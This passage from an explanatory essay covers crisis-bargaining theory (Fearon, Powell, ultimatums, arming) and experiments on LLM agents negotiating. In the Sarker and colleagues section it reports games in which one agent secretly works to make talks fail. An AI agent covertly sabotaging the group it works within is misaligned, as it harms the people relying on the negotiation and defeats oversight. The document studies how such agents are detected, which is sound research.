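| 0.40 | A | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | neither | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | B | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the second row, suppose A demands 0.75 and threatens war. B can safely refuse. A would get 0.50 by attacking but keeps 0.60 by doing nothing, so the threat isn't credible and the border stays where it is.

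In the first row A's threat to fight is credible, but it gets A only its war payoff of 0.50. B offers that much, which leaves A no reason to fight. A can't do better by making the demand itself, because B holds the larger share of the territory while they talk. If both states value the next round at 0.9 of this one, B can refuse, keep 0.60 for another round and then concede 0.50 to A. B would therefore reject any demand above 0.49.

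An ultimatum gives A the full 0.75 only if B's sole alternative is war. Fearon's proposer ensures this by seizing the extra territory first, so that B must either acquiesce or start a war to get it back. In the second row, A's troops could occupy another 0.15. B would then have 0.25 in peace and could expect the same from war, which is just enough for it to acquiesce, although it could have refused a demand for the same territory. This outcome assumes that the seizure doesn't itself start the war, whereas in Powell's model any use of force does.

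The two models also differ on when war is likely. In both, war occurs only when a state is unsure what the other would settle for. In Fearon's model, a shift in military power doesn't change the risk of war as long as there is territory left to demand. If A's chance of winning rises by 0.10, A asks for 0.10 more, and B is as likely to fight as before.

In Powell's model, the risk depends on the gap between A's chance of winning and its existing share. He works out a case in which each state thinks the other's war costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For a gap of d, the probability of war is

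d − d²,

up to a gap of one half, after which it stays at 25 per cent. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the probability of war is zero when A already holds 0.60, 9 per cent when it holds 0.50, and 21 per cent when it holds 0.30. An even balance of power is therefore safest only if the states already share the territory evenly. Powell suggests that this is one reason why empirical studies disagree about whether an even balance prevents war. They had generally not taken the existing division into account.

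### Three states

Suppose three states would get 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 from a war. These payoffs add up to 0.75, so the surplus is again 0.25. If all three must agree, the proposer gives the other two their war payoffs and keeps the rest.

| Proposer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

If two states can settle without the third, A needs only one partner. C will accept no less than 0.20 and B no less than 0.25, so A settles with C, keeps 0.80 and leaves B nothing. A made the same calculation when it needed one other vote to divide 100 units.

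It is less realistic here, though, because a state left out of a settlement can still attack, whereas a state that loses a vote usually can't overturn the result. If B expected to get 0.05 from fighting A and C together, they would have to leave B that much to keep the peace, and A would keep 0.75.

Everyone's payoff from war therefore depends on who would fight whom. The payoffs below are hypothetical. The last column assumes that A makes the proposal, that all three must accept it, and that they all expect the same war if any of them rejects it.

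| Expected war | A | B | C | A's share as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state for itself | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| A and C against B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| A and B against C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| B and C against A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The right to propose is worth 0.25 in every row, since each war wastes the same amount. But A's share ranges from 0.30 to 0.65 depending on the alliances. A state in A's position may gain more from preventing an alliance between B and C than from making the proposal.

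The states may also not know which row they are in. C might join A if A's offer is good enough, or join B because B has promised more. Fearon lists other states' intentions among the things governments know privately, and a government often knows better than its opponent what its ally would fight for. Powell calls the restriction to two states his model's most significant limitation, because one old argument for a balance of power is that several states can combine against any one that tries to dominate.

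### Arming before the talks

What a state gains by arming before a negotiation depends on what the weapons do and who will make the proposal.

| Effect of A's arms | A's share if A proposes | A's share if B proposes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A's chance of winning rises from 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B's war costs rise from 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A's war costs fall from 0.10 to 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

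A better chance of winning helps A whether it proposes or responds. Weapons that would only make the war more destructive for B help A as the proposer, because they lower the minimum B will accept. Shelters that would only protect A's own people help A as the responder, but not as the proposer if it is sure of an agreement.

If a refusal would leave the existing division in place, a small military build-up may gain A nothing. If A already holds a share of 0.60 and war would cost it 0.10, its threat to fight is not credible until its chance of winning passes 0.70. At 0.75, A expects 0.65 from war, so B has to concede 0.05.

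Arms also cost money. If the extra 0.05 costs A 0.03, A gains 0.02 from the build-up, but B can arm too. If B also spends 0.03 and brings A's chance of winning back to 0.60, the division is the same as before and each state is 0.03 poorer.

Powell (2006) compares the cost of deterring an attack with the expected cost of eliminating the threat by force. Suppose that each state must spend 0.15 of the territory's annual value every year to deter the other, and that the winner of a war could stop spending. Peace then leaves the two states 0.70 a year together, while war leaves them 0.75 if its costs are spread over the same years. No division of the territory, whoever proposes it, can make both states prefer an armed peace to war. Both would gain by disarming if each could trust the other to do the same.

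A build-up can also provoke an attack before it is complete. Suppose the territory yields the same benefit every year for ten years, and a war now would settle who gets it for all ten. B can expect 0.25 a year from war, or 2.5 altogether. If B waits, A's chance of winning will rise to 0.80 next year. If A makes the proposals from then on, B will get 0.05 a year. Even if A handed over the whole territory this year, B would have only 1.45 after ten years, so it attacks now. If B were going to make the proposals from next year on, it would get 0.30 a year and would do better to wait.

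A would like to promise to keep its later demands modest, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise. Fearon sees this problem in 1914, when Germany and Austria feared Russia's growing power and Russia could not have bound itself to stay out of the Balkans later. He doubts that this fear alone caused the war, but thinks it may have made German leaders more willing to risk war. A rising state may be better off giving up some of its new strength, if it can do so reliably.

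The territory being bargained over can be a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. One of the Finns' main reasons was that they feared he might use the islands to press for more. Ceding such territory changes the fallback in the next negotiation, much as an accepted proposal does under an evolving default.

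In a later paper, Fearon studied bargaining over territory that affects the odds of winning a war. If extra territory changes those odds only a little, the states reach the same stable division in the long run, almost regardless of which one can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. The proposer's advantage in a single negotiation may therefore not last. If territory changes the odds a great deal, the starting division matters.

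### Ultimatums and other procedures

Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, work out which results of the single-offer model depend on its bargaining procedure. This matters because diplomats often exchange many proposals before a crisis ends. In their basic model, the states either agree on a division or go to war, and only B knows how well it would do in a war.

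Suppose A knows everything except B's war costs, which are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.30. By Fearon's formula, A's best ultimatum is to demand 0.70. B accepts if its war costs are at least 0.10, which happens two thirds of the time, and otherwise it fights.

Even in a longer negotiation, if a B that would fight well and a B that wouldn't both end up settling peacefully, they must get the same terms. Otherwise the one with the worse terms would copy whatever the other said and did. So there is one settlement, which B accepts if its war payoff is low enough and otherwise fights. An ultimatum has the same kind of result. Fey and Kenkel prove that for a very wide range of procedures, some ultimatum would produce the same settlement and the same risk of war.

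A bargaining game can have the same outcome as an ultimatum that A would not choose. Suppose both states announce demands at the same moment and fight if the demands add up to more than 1. This game has many equilibria. In one, B gets 0.40 and there is never a war. In another, B gets 0.30 and the risk of war is one third. B can also get 0.25, with a one-half risk of war. These equilibria match ultimatums in which A demands 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75, but A's best ultimatum is 0.70.

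Alternating offers can take away most of A's advantage. Suppose each state values the next round at 0.9 of this one and gets nothing from the territory until they agree. By Fey and Kenkel's formula, A then asks for about 0.53, and B always accepts. A would do better if it could make an ultimatum. It would demand 0.70 and get about 0.63 on average, counting the third of cases that end in war.

| Result of the ultimatum model | Where it survives | Where it can fail |
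|---|---|---|
| B either accepts a single settlement or fights, depending on its war payoff | Procedures without chance events, if the states don't choose at random; alternating offers with costly delay | Talks that can break down at random |
| No procedure is better for A than an ultimatum | All of these, and talks that can break down at random | Procedures that change what war is worth |
| There is no bargaining after the first offer | Offers in sequence, if delay costs both states | Talks during which the existing division keeps its value, or battles reveal who is stronger |
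| A gets the share it would get with its best ultimatum | Repeated offers by A alone | Alternating offers; simultaneous demands |

In the last row, A can improve its offer after a refusal, but Fey and Kenkel show that it makes the same demand as in the one-shot game and fights if B refuses. If B expected a better offer, it would refuse the first one however weak B was. A would then learn nothing from the refusal and would face the same choice as before. Fey and Kenkel also report that *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) found the same outcome when a state can withdraw its offer.

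Their results don't cover surprise attacks, or threats that make an eventual war more destructive, because these change the war payoffs during the talks. The results can apply after an arms race has ended, but they don't show how the prospect of an ultimatum affects the race.

The finding that bargaining stops after one offer is the easiest to overturn. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, point out that real states often reach peaceful agreements after several offers and counteroffers. They show that this can also happen in theory if the dissatisfied state isn't too impatient. In their model, each state keeps benefiting from its existing share during the talks, so delay wastes nothing.

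An ultimatum also makes it hard for B to convey credibly what it would fight for. In Fearon's model, any B would claim to be tough, so A ignores the claim unless B backs it with something costly, such as mobilising troops. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds that statements can be more credible when the two sides share the gains from avoiding war. A state can then convince its opponent that it is readier to fight by making a higher demand, provided that a credible high demand doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Such communication often makes war less likely.

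Fey and Kenkel checked their theory against 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007. They counted a crisis as having an ultimatum if a state made a specific demand, threatened force and set a deadline. War followed in 8 of the 62 crises with an ultimatum (13 per cent) and in 49 of the 344 without one (14 per cent). Earlier writers had expected ultimatums to make war more likely. Fey and Kenkel argue that states choose whichever procedure suits them best, and that all the best procedures carry the same risk of war.

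With so few wars, the evidence is weak. After adjusting for differences such as the involvement of a major power, the standard error is large enough that ultimatums could cut the odds of war by about three quarters or raise them by 30 per cent. A simpler explanation for the absence of a clear difference could also be that states save their ultimatums for opponents they expect to give in. Fey and Kenkel had no direct measure of who got what, so they used the parties' satisfaction with the outcome, which can't show whether the state that issued the ultimatum captured the surplus.

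## Who makes the proposals among AI agents

The people who design a system of language-model agents usually determine which agent proposes, sometimes without meaning to, whereas states in a crisis have to establish for themselves who makes the final demand. Designers may assign proposing to one agent, let a coordinating agent choose which options the others see, or allow only one side to send offers. Even when every agent can make offers, one may gain an advantage by answering faster than the rest.

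An agent has a setter's monopoly only if the others can't counter its proposal, amend it or deal with someone else.

| Source of control | Can the others counter or amend? | Can they go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has the proposer's role | Only by persuading it, if it also picks the final deal | No, a refusal brings the fallback |
| A coordinating agent chooses which options the others see | Only if they can add options or see the full list | Only if they can contact others directly |
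| The platform lets only one side send offers | They can ask for a different offer, if they can send messages | Yes, if several agents on that side compete |
| One agent answers first | Yes | Yes, until they accept |

### Assigned proposers and coordinating agents

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation game by Abdelnabi and colleagues that comes close to the setter model. One agent opens with the deal it likes best, and the others support it or suggest alternatives for a fixed number of rounds. The first agent alone then chooses and submits the final deal, which succeeds or fails depending on the minimum each party would privately accept. Eavey and Miller's committees likewise let voters haggle before the setter made her only formal proposal.

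A coordinating agent can have similar power without writing any proposals. Suppose a company's agents have to agree on a project budget and send their suggestions to a coordinator that prefers large budgets. The suggestions are $50,000 and $80,000, the agent with the decisive vote wants $50,000, and the project gets nothing if the vote fails. If the coordinator puts only the $80,000 budget to the vote, it passes, because $80,000 is closer to what the decisive agent wants than nothing is. The coordinator loses this power if the voting agents can see both suggestions and choose between them.

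A search tool can also determine which options an agent considers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and a purchase is worth nothing unless it meets every requirement. When the search tool showed each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Both models did worse when they had to write their own queries and look through ordinary search results.

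That ideal search tool worked in the customers' interest. A tool that favoured one seller could leave out that seller's cheaper rivals, and a customer's agent that relied on the tool might never learn about them.

### What the message rules allow

On Bansal and colleagues' platform, a customer's agent can search, send text messages and pay. A business's agent can send text messages and proposals for orders, which list the items, quantities and prices. To buy something, the customer's agent pays for a particular proposal. It can't submit an order on its own terms, but it can ask for a better offer or write to another business.

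Each business therefore controls its own offers but not what else the customer can buy. Suppose a meal is worth $24 to a customer. If only one restaurant sold it, and the customer had to take its price or go without, the restaurant could charge $24. If another restaurant sold the same meal for $12, the customer's fallback would be to buy it there, so the first restaurant could charge at most $12.

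Widely used standards for communication between agents don't specify who may make proposals. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that these standards govern how messages travel but don't ensure that a negotiation is efficient or hard to manipulate.

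Albayaydh and Zhao add a set of bargaining rules to A2A. The rules define separate messages for offers, counter-offers, acceptances, rejections and disclosures of information. They also specify whose turn it is and when the talks end. A program checks each message against the rules before delivering it. When two agents bargain, they take turns making offers.

A small change to such rules could greatly affect who has power. In the earlier example of two parties dividing 100 units, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer gave the proposer all 100, while alternating offers left the first proposer with about 52.6.

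Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two models. Under the structured rules, every negotiation ended in agreement. In free conversation, about 97 per cent did with one model and 93 per cent with the other, so the rules prevented only one or two failures in 30. These rates don't show whether the agent that made an offer got more of the surplus.

Rules also don't guarantee that agents will bargain as theory predicts. In a separate auction experiment, each agent's best strategy under the rules was to bid exactly what the item was worth to it. One model did so in every trial, and the other did so in 3.3 per cent.

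### Taking the first proposal

In the market experiments of October 2025, Bansal and colleagues also tested whether it matters which business makes its proposal first. Customers' agents chose the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions.

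The weakest bias was GPT-4.1's when it was hiring contractors. It chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a 4.5-fold advantage that falls below the paper's summary figure of 10 to 30 times. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

The order of the search results had much less effect on the stronger models. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in different orders, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B favoured the last business listed, choosing it 57.1 per cent of the time for restaurants and 66.7 per cent for contractors. A model can therefore show little bias towards any position in a list and still accept the first proposal it receives.

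This bias rewards speed even though every business has the same right to make proposals. Suppose a contractor earns $50 from each job. At GPT-4.1's rates, it would earn an average of $30 per request by answering first and about $6.65 by answering third, so a faster system would gain it up to about $23 per request. Cutting its price might gain it nothing, because the customer's agent may have paid someone else before seeing the lower price.

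How much a fast business could charge depends on what the customer's agent will accept. Suppose again that a meal is worth $24 to the customer and that restaurants charge $12 on average. If the agent accepts the first meal worth more than its price, the fastest restaurant can charge almost $24, as a setter could. If the agent refuses to pay more than the average price, the restaurant can charge at most $12.

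Bansal and colleagues did not test whether sellers would exploit the bias in this way. The agents in their market didn't learn from earlier sales, so fast businesses had no chance to discover that they could raise prices. The experiment therefore shows that speed affects who makes the sale, but it doesn't show that the fastest seller captures the surplus.

Another of their results suggests the bias may already hurt customers. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit after paying fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor proposals early and accepted them. But longer lists may also have confused the models, and the experiment didn't separate the two explanations.

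A platform might reduce the advantage of speed by collecting proposals for a fixed time and then showing them all together. The businesses would still make every proposal, but none would gain by answering before its rivals.

### Opening offers as anchors

Going first can also help an agent when the other side has time to reply. People often settle near the first number they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. In theory, an opening price that adds no new information should not influence an agent that knows what it wants.

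In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery time, colour and warranty. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and each had its own randomly chosen priorities. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either agent proposed and had little to do with how much the buyer or the seller cared about the price.

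This pattern fits anchoring but doesn't prove it, because Cosentino and colleagues varied what the agents knew about each other, not who opened or the opening price. Something else, such as an early discussion of expensive features, may have raised both the opening and the final price in some negotiations.

In the same study, agents also made poor use of what they knew. When the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's own score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 1 is an agent's ideal deal. The agents often identified the other side's priorities correctly but gave way on them without getting enough in return. A setter needs to know what a responder will accept and make full use of that knowledge, so an agent like this might gain less from the right to propose than the model predicts.

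*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of bargaining tests called AgoraBench. In one test, a buyer's agent negotiated for a camera. The experimenters had the seller open at either $550 or $520, or had the buyer make the first offer.

| Buyer's model | Average price after seller opens at $550 | Average price after seller opens at $520 | Average price after buyer opens |
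|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

When the seller opened $30 lower, the final price fell by about $5 to $15. This is better evidence of anchoring than the car negotiations, because Oh and colleagues set the opening price themselves. Two of the three buyers did best when they opened, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst. These are old models, and three are too few to establish that buyers generally gain by going first.

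A buyer can also lose the benefit of a low offer by failing to stick to it. Oh and colleagues describe a negotiation in which a buyer running on GPT-4o-mini offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and later went back to $480 before agreeing.

First offers also affect newer models in a market where nobody has a special right to propose. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) recreates a trading experiment that Vernon Smith ran with people in 1962. The market has 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each with a private reservation price, the price at which a trade would bring no profit. The computer repeatedly picks a random trader, who can then quote a price. A buyer must bid more than the highest existing bid, and a seller must ask for less than the lowest existing ask. A trade happens when a new quote meets the best one from the other side.

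GPT-5.4 traders reacted strongly to the first quote. In all but one case, the side that quoted second opened at its reservation price, the worst price it would accept. For example, if a seller asked for $2.80, a buyer willing to pay at most $2.25 could bid $1.50 and raise the bid later. A GPT-5.4 buyer typically bid the full $2.25 instead, which would leave it no profit if a seller accepted.

The pattern was partly reversed with GPT-5.4-mini. In some runs, the side that quoted first opened at its reservation price, and the other side tried to make a profit. So the side that gains an early advantage can differ even between two models from the same company.

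A favourable opening quote doesn't guarantee a sale. After the opening quotes, GPT-5.4 traders usually improved their prices by only one cent at a time, and many never reached a deal. They averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round, compared with six in a competitive equilibrium. Struski and colleagues compare the profits the two sides sought in their opening quotes, which may differ from what they earned.

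### Distrusted proposers

When several agents take turns proposing, the others may judge a proposal by who makes it as well as by what it contains. Sarker and colleagues studied this in games where five agents negotiate over a project with five issues and four options for each, which allows 1,024 deals. Each agent knows only its own scores for the options and its own reversion payoff.

The agents take turns proposing a complete deal, and the others vote on it. A deal needs the support of four of the five agents, counting the proposer, and the first deal to pass is final. If nothing passes in 15 rounds, every agent gets its reversion payoff. No agent has a monopoly on proposals, because each can propose at most three times and a rejection usually gives someone else a turn.

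One agent in each group is secretly trying to make the talks fail. If all the agents propose equally often, this saboteur gets a fifth of the turns and can waste them on deals that the others are unlikely to accept.

The same five agents play 20 games. In some versions of the experiment, each rates the others' trustworthiness after every game and carries the ratings into the next. Sarker and colleagues compare three ways to produce them. An agent can count good and bad behaviour and let a formula calculate the rating, score the others against fixed criteria, or choose its own criteria. In the main set of games, agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast gave the saboteur the lowest rating in at least 82.5 per cent of cases by the fifth game, whichever method they used.

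When a proposal was better for a voting agent than its fallback, the agent accepted it 9 to 40 percentage points more often from a trusted proposer than from a distrusted one. The right to propose may therefore be worth less to an agent with a bad reputation. But most of the distrusted proposers were saboteurs, whose offers may also have been less attractive, so reputation may not explain the whole difference.

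Trust also changed what agents proposed. Because a deal can survive one rejection, a proposer can ignore the agent it trusts least. Without trust ratings, at most 13 per cent of the proposals that Sarker and colleagues classified were designed to pass without the saboteur's vote. The share rose to 19 to 37 per cent with ratings, and to 41 to 52 per cent when agents were also told how to use them. These proposers left out the agent whose vote they didn't expect to win, whereas a setter under majority rule leaves out the responder whose vote would take the largest concession to win.

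Agents often failed to reach agreement even when they knew whom to trust. Many failed games came close, but one honest agent who was bargaining hard joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that every honest agent could have accepted. Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as how much the agreement rate would rise if agents made the best use of the trust ratings they already have.

They estimated a minimum size for this gap by giving Grok agents the same ratings with and without instructions on how to use them. These results come from games with one hard bargainer and three honest agents that were more flexible.

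| How agents produced their ratings | Agreement with ratings alone | Agreement with the same ratings and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting good and bad behaviour | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Fixed criteria | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Their own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The instructions helped much less when every agent had the same uninformative rating, so the information in the ratings mattered too. In games with two hard bargainers, the improvements were only 3.5 to 8 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Gemini agents identified the saboteur well but reached agreement about as often with the instructions as without them.

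Sarker and colleagues don't report whether proposers do better than other agents. They give the honest agents' average gain over their reversion payoffs, but no separate figure for the agent whose proposal passed. One could look for a proposer's advantage by comparing what each agent earns when its own proposal passes with what it earns when another agent's does.

### Isolating the right to propose

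None of these experiments varies only who may propose in a group of three or more agents. AgoraBench varies which agent makes the first offer, but it has only two agents and both can make counter-offers. Sarker and colleagues use the same order of proposers in every version of their game to isolate the effect of trust. Albayaydh and Zhao asked three agents to divide resources fairly, but only 4.2 per cent of the trials succeeded, too few to give usable results.

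A direct test could have three copies of the same model divide 100 units in at most two rounds. A proposal would need two votes to pass, and every copy would get nothing if both proposals failed. In one version, the same copy would propose in both rounds. In the other, a random draw before each round would choose the proposer.

If the copies care only about their own shares and don't mind waiting, theory predicts that the permanent proposer gets all 100 units. With random draws, the first proposer would keep 66.7, as in the earlier game with three equal players. The experimenters would also need to vary the order in which the copies appear and reply, since a preference for whichever copy came first could be mistaken for an effect of the right to propose.

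## How AI agents respond to the fallback

When one software agent makes a single offer to another, the setter model predicts that the proposer will offer exactly the responder's reversion payoff and that the responder will accept anything at least that good.

The fallback depends on what the agent's owner and the platform have arranged. Suppose a company's agent is buying boxes worth $20 each to the company, and a supplier's agent makes a final offer.

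| What follows a refusal | Company's gain per box | Highest price its agent should accept |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | $0 | $20 |
| The agent buys from another supplier at $14 | $6 | $14 |
| The existing contract continues at $15 | $5 | $15 |
| A timeout rule places the order at the list price of $18 | $2 | $18 |
| A human buyer takes over and gets a price of $15, at a cost of $1 per box in staff time | $4 | $16 |

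An agent that treats every refusal as "no trade" might pay $19 when the company could have paid $14 elsewhere.

### Ultimatum games with a fallback of zero

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six language models play ultimatum games with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the prompt described its opponent as a person or another AI. The model chose an offer when it was the proposer and gave the smallest share it would accept when it was the responder. The researchers ran each combination 50 times.

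| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum share demanded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig found that some responses were close to the selfish prediction, some resembled the 40 to 50 per cent that people usually offer, and some gave away more than half. A single model could switch between these patterns. By their estimates, Llama 3.3 offered about 92 per cent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but 20 per cent when it advised a person.

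The stakes shouldn't affect the share a proposer offers, but for most models they did. Four of the six offered between 5 and 13 percentage points less for each tenfold increase in the stakes. Gemma offered about 6 points more, and GPT-5 mini showed no clear change.

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much of the highest attainable payoff each proposer gave up. When both players were AIs, this ranged from 8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 96 per cent for Llama 3.3. The estimates depend heavily on the minimum offer the responder would accept. Araujo and Uhlig assumed a minimum of 25 per cent for human responders, and for AI responders they used the proposing model's own average demand as a responder. They counted any offer below the minimum as a total loss.

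This measure can make a tiny shortfall look enormous. It shows GPT-5 mini giving up 96 per cent when it advised a person playing against an AI. Yet the estimates imply that it offered about 0.7 per cent on average, against an average demand of about 0.8 per cent. It was nearly right about the limit, but most of its offers counted as failures.

The overly generous offers are harder to defend. Many of the models' written explanations presented generosity as a way to avoid a refusal, and a setter who doesn't know the responder's limit has reason to offer more. But if the responder is certain to accept 50, a setter who offers 68 gives up 18 and gains nothing. Araujo and Uhlig caution that the models' explanations don't reliably show how they arrived at their offers.

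A refusal in these games always leaves both sides with nothing. GPT-5 mini's low offers therefore fit the setter model, but a language model that kept nearly everything regardless of the responder's fallback would also make low offers. The ultimatum prompts in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) and *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) use the same fallback of zero. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), the receiver gets nothing after a refusal but the proposer keeps its share, so the proposer loses nothing if its offer is refused.

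### Contracts worse than no deal

An agent can mistakenly sign a contract that loses money even when the fallback is zero. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how often this happens in a simulated supply chain. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. If they failed to agree, both earned nothing.

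The main experiment had 2,160 negotiations, in which each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself. Efficiency in the table is the two agents' combined profit as a share of the largest possible total.

| | AI agents | Theoretical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Efficiency before the cost of delay | 95.4% | 100% |
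| Efficiency after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Each agent's prompt included the rate at which payoffs lost value per round. If a payoff keeps 90 per cent of its value each round, a deal in round three is worth 19 per cent less than the same deal in round one. Liang and Xu treat the lower efficiency figure as a stress test, because a round between two language models takes seconds and may cost a real company very little.

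The high agreement rate looks less impressive because some of the contracts were bad. In 6.5 per cent of negotiations, at least one side accepted an expected loss, although both agents had instructions to reject such terms. The rate of such losses was 19.2 per cent for the weakest model from each company, 0.6 per cent for the middle ones and zero for the strongest.

Two models accounted for nearly all of these contracts, GPT-4o-mini at 36.2 per cent and Qwen2.5-14B at 20.0 per cent. They were the only two that didn't reason at length before answering, but they were also the oldest, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning made the difference.

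Most of the errors came from buyers who paid more than they could expect to earn. Suppose the buyer resells units at $60 each, and demand averages 40 units with a standard deviation of 10. A buyer who pays $2,500 for 60 units can expect to sell only about 40 of them, for roughly $2,400, and so lose about $100. The mistake is easy to make because the deal would be profitable if all 60 units sold, for $3,600. The seller has a simpler calculation, since it only has to compare the payment with its production cost.

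Liang and Xu kept the payoff from failed talks at zero throughout but varied how patient each side was, which changes what a party can expect from refusing an offer and continuing to bargain. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer's predicted share of the surplus was about 13 per cent, and AI buyers got 40 per cent. When the buyer was much more patient, the predicted share was about 91 per cent, and AI buyers got 71 per cent. The AI buyers' share therefore moved in the predicted direction, but by only 31 percentage points instead of 78.

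This result comes the closest of these to testing the fallback. It suggests that an agent's terms may improve when refusal becomes more attractive, but by less than theory predicts. However, patience also affects how both sides value a delayed agreement, so changing the fallback itself could have a different effect.

### Training a seller to refuse

A seller's agent that can talk to several buyers has more than one fallback. If it refuses one buyer, it can try another, and if it runs out of time, it keeps the product. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use these fallbacks. A seller faced three buyers with different hidden budgets and could send seven messages in total, with at most three to any one buyer.

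Liu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A sale at or above cost earned up to 1 point, depending on the price, and no sale earned 0. The agent lost a point if it offered or accepted a price below cost or broke the format rules. It could therefore learn that no deal is better than a loss but worse than a profit.

| Seller | Ended in a deal | Share of available surplus captured in those deals | Offered or accepted a price below cost |
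|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 35.5% | 4.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 82.8% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning | 68.0% | 18.1% | 0.0% |

The agent's below-cost errors fell from about 25 per cent to 0.5 per cent over the first 12 of 72 training steps. It then learned to close more deals, still at prices near cost. It started to get much higher prices only after about step 30, as it learned to find the buyer with the largest budget.

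One test product, a stroller caddy, had a list price of $34.99 and cost the seller $18.75. Before training, the agent wrote to a single buyer and sold for $19.00, although another buyer would have paid up to $40.11. After training, it approached all three buyers, kept asking for the list price, and sold for $32.50.

Liu and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are too agreeable and put closing a deal ahead of getting a good price. The untrained Qwen model is a poor example, since it closed only about a third of its negotiations in this market. A second market, with five buyers and nine messages, gives better evidence. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning closed 95.1 per cent of its negotiations there and captured 42.1 per cent of the surplus in those deals. The trained agent closed only 70.7 per cent but captured 77.0 per cent of the surplus, and its average score was higher, at 0.54 against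 0.40.

The trained agent's lower deal rate is consistent with the prediction that a responder should accept anything better than its fallback. While other buyers remain, the seller's fallback is the chance of selling to one of them, which may be worth much more than keeping the product. A seller that rejects an offer to wait for another buyer sometimes ends up with no deal.

### People and models in groups of three

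Negotiators who trade goods they already own can fall back on keeping them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a conventional program in this setting. Players in groups of three took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everybody, and each player had their own private values for the other colours. Anyone who refused a trade kept their own chips.

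Suppose a red chip is worth $0.80 to A and $0.30 to B, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If A offers six green chips for six red ones, A gains $1.80 and B gains $1.20. If A offers only four green chips for them, A gains $2.80 and B gains $0.20. B does better accepting either offer than refusing, but a setter who knew B's values would choose the second.

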